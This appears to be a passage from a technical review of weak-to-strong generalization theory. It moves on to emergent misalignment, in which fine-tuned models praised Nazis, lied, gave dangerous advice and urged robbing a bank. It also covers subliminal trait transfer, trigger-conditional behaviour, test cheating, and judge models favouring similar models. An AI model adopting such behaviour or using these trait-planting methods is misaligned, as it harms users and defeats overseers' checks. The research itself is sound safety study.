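Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use geometry instead of neighbours. They study predictions that are numbers, such as the size of a tumour, and measure every error as an average squared difference. The misfit is the student's error on the supervisor's labels. Under the conditions below,

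student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student must be the best fit to unlimited labels from the supervisor, and its class must contain the correct function. The class must also be convex, so that the average of any two models in it is also in it. This is true if training changes only a linear last layer. The proof treats each model as a point, with squared error as squared distance:

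1. The student is the point in its class closest to the supervisor.
2. Because the class is convex, the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside it.
3. That line can't make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the line to the supervisor. Otherwise, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor.
4. With an angle of 90 degrees or more, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

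Suppose each point has two coordinates and the student can represent only the first, so it copies the supervisor's first coordinate and sets the second to 0.

| Truth | Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| (0, 2) | (3, 3) | 10 | 9 | 13 |

The formula is exact in the top two rows. In the bottom row, the student's class doesn't contain the truth, and the student is worse than its supervisor even though the misfit is 9. A large misfit may mean that the student didn't copy the supervisor's mistakes or that it couldn't learn what the supervisor got right. For a class that nearly contains the truth, Charikar and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as the class gets closer to it.

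The result covers only the labelled distribution, and it can fail after a covariate shift. Suppose the supervisor is a radiologist who measures tumours correctly on small scans and 2 mm too large on big ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If the student can only be wrong by the same amount on both, it learns to measure 1 mm too large. On the source, the supervisor's mean squared error is 2, the misfit is 1 and the student's error is 1, as the formula predicts. If the hospital then uses the student only on small scans, the student's error is still 1, while the supervisor's is 0.

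Later work relaxed the conditions, again for the labelled distribution. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. But the softmax step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities generally makes the class nonconvex. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a class that contains the truth. Their version averages over training runs and adds a residual to the right-hand side:

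student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

The residual is zero if the student matches the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced it. For squared error, the gain then equals the variation among those supervisors' predictions. Averaging largely removes mistakes that vary from one supervisor to another, but not mistakes they all make.

Training also tends to reduce the gain, because it reduces the student's disagreement with its supervisor. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student that closely imitates its supervisor also inherits its poor calibration. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a student that matches its probabilities will be just as overconfident. This result also assumes that the labelled distribution stays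 the same.

### Theories of correction from 2026

The misfit result describes a trained student and takes its features as given. Several papers from 2026 study how training produces such a student. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction is typically within about half a degree of perpendicular to the correct one. On hard tasks of this kind, a student that starts from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions.

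Pretraining can help by starting the student closer to the correct direction. Let r be its distance from that direction. Within a certain region, the average pull of training towards the correct direction is at least

μr² − φr

where μ measures the strength of the true signal and φ limits the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. The pull is certain to be positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the student improves until r is about 0.2, leaving aside the noise of training, and may then stall. It has surpassed a supervisor whose own distance is 0.3. The proof guarantees such a region only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction for the three functions examined, although simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Early checkpoints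 failed to surpass their supervisors, while later ones succeeded after a fairly sharp transition. Both the theory and these tests concern the labelled distribution.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a two-layer reward model as the student. Pretraining has narrowed the useful direction to one of a small set of s candidates, and training on a weak supervisor's labels is enough to identify it. The number of training steps this takes depends on s, not on the full number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is s^1.5, or 1,000 steps for s = 100.

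Their theorem doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, since the guaranteed accuracy of the direction is no better than the supervisor's. They also prove that features for other tasks survive, whereas standard fine-tuning can destroy features similar to the new one. But standard fine-tuning in this comparison also uses a different input distribution, so the supervisor's labels may not be what protects the features. The guarantee that features survive doesn't bound the student's error on a shifted target.

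Improvement can also come from sources other than pretraining. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse a linear student with the same features and training method as its supervisor. The student can outperform the supervisor if it is trained on an intermediate number of the supervisor's labels. As a simplified example, suppose a task has five patterns that add 9, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04 to a model's error if it fails to learn them. The supervisor has learned all five, each with an error of 0.5, so its total error is 2.5. Each extra label lets the student copy one more pattern, starting with the strongest.

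| Labels | Error from patterns not yet learned | Error copied from the supervisor | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.29 | 0.5 | 5.79 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.0 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

The student outperforms its supervisor with two, three or four labels. With fewer, it misses too much of the signal, and with more, it copies too much noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the limited number of labels an active bottleneck. When they gave the student more features than its supervisor had, the bottleneck was whichever was scarcer, labels or features. Adding labels was harmful only when labels were the bottleneck.

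They cite a large study of language-model distillation in which extra labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage, which fits the theory. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account of linear regression, in which the student filters out noise from the supervisor's training. Both analyses use the same distribution for labelling and testing. They also explain the removal of noise better than the removal of systematic mistakes. If the radiologist's misreading of the band is one of the strongest patterns in the labels, the student will copy it early.

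### Choosing supervisors by the mistakes a student inherits

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Li and Cai work out what this means for combining several supervisors of a linear student, including the case where two supervisors have unrelated errors and the student would reach zero error with correct labels.

| | Error the student inherits | Error the student filters out | Total error |
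|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Supervisor 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Supervisor 2 is more accurate, but a student trained on its labels has an error of 4, compared with 1 for a student of Supervisor 1. The combined labels are most accurate with weights of 29% for Supervisor 1 and 71% for Supervisor 2, but a student trained on them has an error of about 2.1. Weights of 80% and 20% reduce the student's error to 0.8. Li and Cai prove that the usual weighting can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor, measured by how much the student's error exceeds what it would be with correct labels.

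A modest set of correct labels can be enough to determine the best weights, as in the earlier example with two hypothetical worlds. Those weights depend on the part of the supervisors' labels that the student can reproduce. Whether the student will beat its supervisors depends on the part it can't reproduce, so the hospital might know how to combine its radiologists and still not know whether the student will be more accurate than they are.

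These results hold for one distribution. After a covariate shift, the student may inherit more of one supervisor's errors and fewer of another's, so the hospital would need correctly labeled target images to choose the weights.

### When the pretrained answers follow another standard

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a conditional shift. A pretrained model already contains several ways of answering, and the target task requires a different mixture of them for the same inputs. The supervisor's labels show the new mixture, but with mistakes.

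Training on those labels can leave an error that no amount of data removes. An alternative is label refinement, in which one shows the pretrained model some of the supervisor's labelled examples and has it answer the questions again. Suppose the model can apply either the old or the new biopsy guideline, and a careless radiologist provides examples that follow the new one. If the model infers "new guideline" only 90% of the time, it will still give the old answer on 10% of the images with nodules, although it could give the right one. The radiologist's slips don't appear directly in the refined labels, but they make it harder for the model to infer which guideline applies.

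Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third method could recover the correct answers by estimating the mixture and the supervisor's errors separately. They describe it as an idealized procedure that may not be practical for language models. It also needs enough structure in the data to distinguish a new standard from a supervisor's mistake, and that structure is missing if the supervisor makes the same mistake every time.

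### When supervisor and student share their mistakes

Most explanations of how a student corrects its supervisor's errors require the two to differ in a useful way, and similar pretraining can remove that difference. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions and the pretrained student, before seeing the labels, is wrong on 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 2% of questions, and perfectly combining their knowledge would give 98% accuracy. If their mistakes overlap more, so that both are wrong on 8%, the limit is 92%.

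*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures such overlap with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options would, by chance, both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The published measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

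Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The experiments didn't involve a shift between labelling and testing. The relationship is a correlation, and tasks on which two models differ may have other features that make improvement easier. It is still consistent with the misfit result, since a student that already makes the same mistake as its supervisor would not be expected to depart from the label.

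Similarity also makes the mistakes harder to notice. The same researchers had nine language models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A company that uses one model to label data and a related model to check the student may therefore miss errors that all three share.

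Human supervisors don't share a student's pretraining, but that pretraining includes a great deal of what people write, including their common mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human judgement so well that imitating it becomes easy, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had no ready-made features for a small model's errors. If textbooks and old reports often mistake the bright band for a lesion, an image model trained on them may need only a few of the radiologist's labels to learn the same mistake.

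## Narrow faulty training data with effects on unrelated tasks

Large language models trained on faulty data for one task sometimes behave differently on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. By comparison, a student that copies the radiologist's mistakes misreads scans, but one would not expect it to behave differently outside radiology.

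### Insecure code and two controls

The training data were 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets:

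| Dataset | User's request | Answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for teaching or another legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The educational dataset shows that flawed code alone doesn't produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write such code for a class, but that giving it to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions.

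Dubiński's team later found that training on the educational control can also produce misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers in the same test.

### Replications with wrong advice

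Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the code with advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training on wrong answers in any one field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

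The effect also appeared when the supervisor only gave scores. When the team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, the model became misaligned in several fields.

The harm tends to grow as the model gets better at the faulty task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on risky financial advice and other faulty data. In most cases, lower training loss went with more misalignment elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a more exact relationship in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They trained five models on unsafe medical advice under many settings and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about medicine and about do-it-yourself repairs. After a probit transformation, the two rates followed a straight line, as accuracies often do, and all five models fell close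 to the same line.

Changing the training settings mostly moved a model along the line. Changing which layers the team trained altered the line's slope, from 0.63 for the first three layers to 0.37 for the last three. If 50% of a model's medical answers and 31% of its repair answers are unsafe, and the medical rate then rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to 55% with the steeper slope and 45% with the shallower one.

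Other replications suggest that the effect is real but sensitive to details. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early removed it and kept 93% of task performance on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is applied to the same answers, and that they can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

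### Why a narrow fault spreads

The leading explanation is that changing a general trait of the model is the easiest way to fit the faulty data. A model trained on a lot of fiction and online argument can already imitate malicious characters. Making it a little more like such a character raises the probability of insecure code or bad medical advice, and also changes its answers on other subjects.

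*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* tests whether a general change is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. Ordinary training on bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalize it for departing from the original model's behaviour in other fields. It then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

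The narrow solution exists, but it needed a larger change in the weights than the general solution and still had a higher loss on the training data. It also deteriorated faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

In a discussion of these results, one of the researchers offered a possible reason for the higher loss. A narrowly bad model has to recognize medical questions, and its loss is high when it fails to. Suppose it fails on one medical question in twenty, and gives the bad answer a probability of 90% when it recognizes the question and 1% when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.33. A generally bad model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 80% has a loss of only 0.22. A commenter objected that large models rarely fail to recognize a medical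 question, and the researchers hadn't yet tested the explanation.

Studies of internal representations provide more direct evidence of a general trait. Wang's team broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers, and then strengthened or weakened the leading candidates. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

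In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero when researchers blocked a set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

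In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that a single trait explains all the cases. They compare the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Blocking the insecure-code direction in a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Changing only the format of the data, for example by recasting medical advice as code, roughly halved the misalignment rate on average. These results are compatible with a general change that is easy for training to make, but which change is easiest seems to depend on the data.

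### The bounds on an unrelated task

In the insecure-code experiment, the source inputs are coding requests and the target inputs are everyday questions. These are easy to tell apart, so the HΔH bound again allows nearly any target error. The bound holds for the misaligned student, but it is no lower for a student trained on secure code.

The divergence is the same for the harmful dataset and the secure control, because the two contain exactly the same requests. The student's imitation error can also be the same, since a student can reproduce secure and insecure answers equally well. Only the supervisor's source error differs, at 0 for secure code and 1 for insecure code if every insecure answer counts as wrong. An overseer who measured it would know that the labels were bad, but not whether the student had only become a poor programmer or would also give harmful advice on other subjects,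 such as telling people to rob banks.

The requests in the educational dataset differ from ordinary coding requests, so a detector that compares inputs would flag this largely harmless dataset and pass the insecure one.

Once someone knows that the training data are harmful, a prompt's distance from those data can still help predict where the harm will appear. Li's team took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each was from the training prompts in the original model's representation. After training, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training.

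The line found by Mukherjee and colleagues gives a more useful forecast than the bounds, but it requires first measuring how often earlier models behaved badly on the unrelated task. Even then, predictions for a model left out of the fit accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in excessive flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

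Insecure code is at least visibly bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can also acquire a trait from data in which neither the trait nor any error is visible, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the usual procedure, which works as follows for a preference for owls:

1. Tell the supervisor, a language model, that it loves owls.
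2. Have it continue random sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining sequences.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before training. Similar procedures can transfer abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a supervisor that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and training on its answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

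The supervisor and student generally have to start from the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Let δ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the supervisor, and let J(x) describe how the model's output on input x responds to each weight. If δ is small, the student's output initially differs from the supervisor's by J(x)δ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

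η · J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and δ is η · ‖J(x)δ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the supervisor in weight space, or at least not away from it, whatever x is about.

For example, suppose a model's number output is a + b, its preference for owls is a, and both weights start at 0. The supervisor has a = 1 and b = 0, so its number output is 1. Training a student to match that output raises both weights to 0.5, which gives the student half the supervisor's preference for owls. If the student were a different model whose preference for owls depended on a third weight, c, matching the numbers would not change that preference.

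*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original proof covers only the first step near the shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that longer training will transfer the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the effect's strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that one model, Ministral, did not show it.

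A supervisor can pass on a trait without writing any of the student's training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained on its own outputs picked up the hidden preference of a judge that only scored them. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student. The known risk therefore comes mainly from supervisor models closely related to the student, not from people.

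Subliminal learning is an even harder case for the bounds than insecure code. Any list of numbers in the requested format is an acceptable answer, so the supervisor's source error is zero. A supervisor without the trait can answer the same prompts, also with zero source error, to produce a control dataset. Neither the source error nor the divergence then distinguishes the dataset that transfers the trait from the control.

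### From numbers to images

In November 2026, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues extended the effect to images in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images, as the base for supervisors and students. Each student trained on 100,000 number sequences and no images. The team then showed it unrelated pictures, such as clouds and other animals, and measured how far its internal representation of them had moved towards pictures of the supervisor's favourite thing:

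image shift = movement towards the trait / distance from other concepts to the trait

The shift was in the expected direction for 53 of 56 students. It averaged 5.4% for animals and colours, compared with −0.1% for students whose supervisor had no special trait. The supervisors' own shifts were larger, and the students carried between 0.13 and 0.46 of them:

| Kind of trait | Supervisor's image shift | Student's image shift | Ratio |
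|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 22.7% | 5.0% | 0.22 |
| Colours | 12.9% | 5.9% | 0.46 |
| Art styles | 38.7% | 9.0% | 0.23 |
| Patterns | 62.6% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| Other objects and animals | 18.9% | 2.4% | 0.13 |

The ratio for colours is somewhat inflated, because one of the three colour supervisors moved images away from its own colour and lowered the average.

The students acquired the supervisor's topic more reliably than its attitude toward that topic. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving supervisor named a cat 42% of the time and students of a cat-hating supervisor 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. An image generator that used a cat student as its text encoder also drew cats about 9 percentage points more often when asked for "My favorite cute creature". Colours and art styles barely appeared in generated images.

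*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Amjith's team also mostly used LoRA, but two cat students still made the generator draw more cats when all of their language model's weights were trained.

### Mixtures of good and bad data

One objection to these experiments is that their datasets are much more uniformly bad than any real supervisor's labels. Every answer in the insecure dataset is insecure, whereas a fallible radiologist reads most scans correctly.

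Diluting the bad data helps, but studies disagree about how much bad data it takes to cause harm. Wang's team found that misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of a mixture with secure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the usual tests still detected no misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, one part bad medical advice to five parts good advice from other fields was enough to cause misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that safety and accuracy both fell markedly with only 10% incorrect data.

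Diluting the faulty data can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on everyday questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
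| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In some cases, adding good data makes the effect of bad data stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences for users called Michael. A student trained on these alone never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary sequences written for other users were added to the training data, the student responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Similarly, mixing examples of cheating on tests with ordinary answers raised misalignment from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the special instruction that had accompanied the cheating.

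Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, the task is an input of strength 3, the name Michael is an input of strength 1, and the trait should equal 1 when both are present. The smallest weights that fit are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the name, so an unrelated question that mentions Michael produces only 0.1 of the trait. The added examples contain the task without the name or the trait, so the weights must become 0 for the task and 1 for the name. The same question then produces the full trait.

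A supervisor's systematic errors have a similar structure. The radiologist's wrong labels are all on images with the bright band, and the correct labels on other images provide the contrast. This helps the student associate the error with the band, but the error need not reflect any broader trait. An honest misreading may differ in this respect from advice that someone wrote to be harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists coherence, meaning that the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional, as one of the drivers of broad misalignment.

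Of these studies, Zhang and colleagues ran the test closest to real supervision, using human-written answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Wrong answers therefore don't explain all of the harm. Further training may also have made the model forget part of its earlier safety training.

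A supervisor's honest errors may still be risky if the student knows better. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. In weak-to-strong training, a capable student may recognize that many of the labels are wrong and learn to give those answers anyway. The weak-to-strong experiments in earlier sections scored students on the training task or a closely related one, so they would not have detected a wider change in behaviour. A developer could check for such a change by asking the student unrelated questions before and after training, some in the format of the training data.
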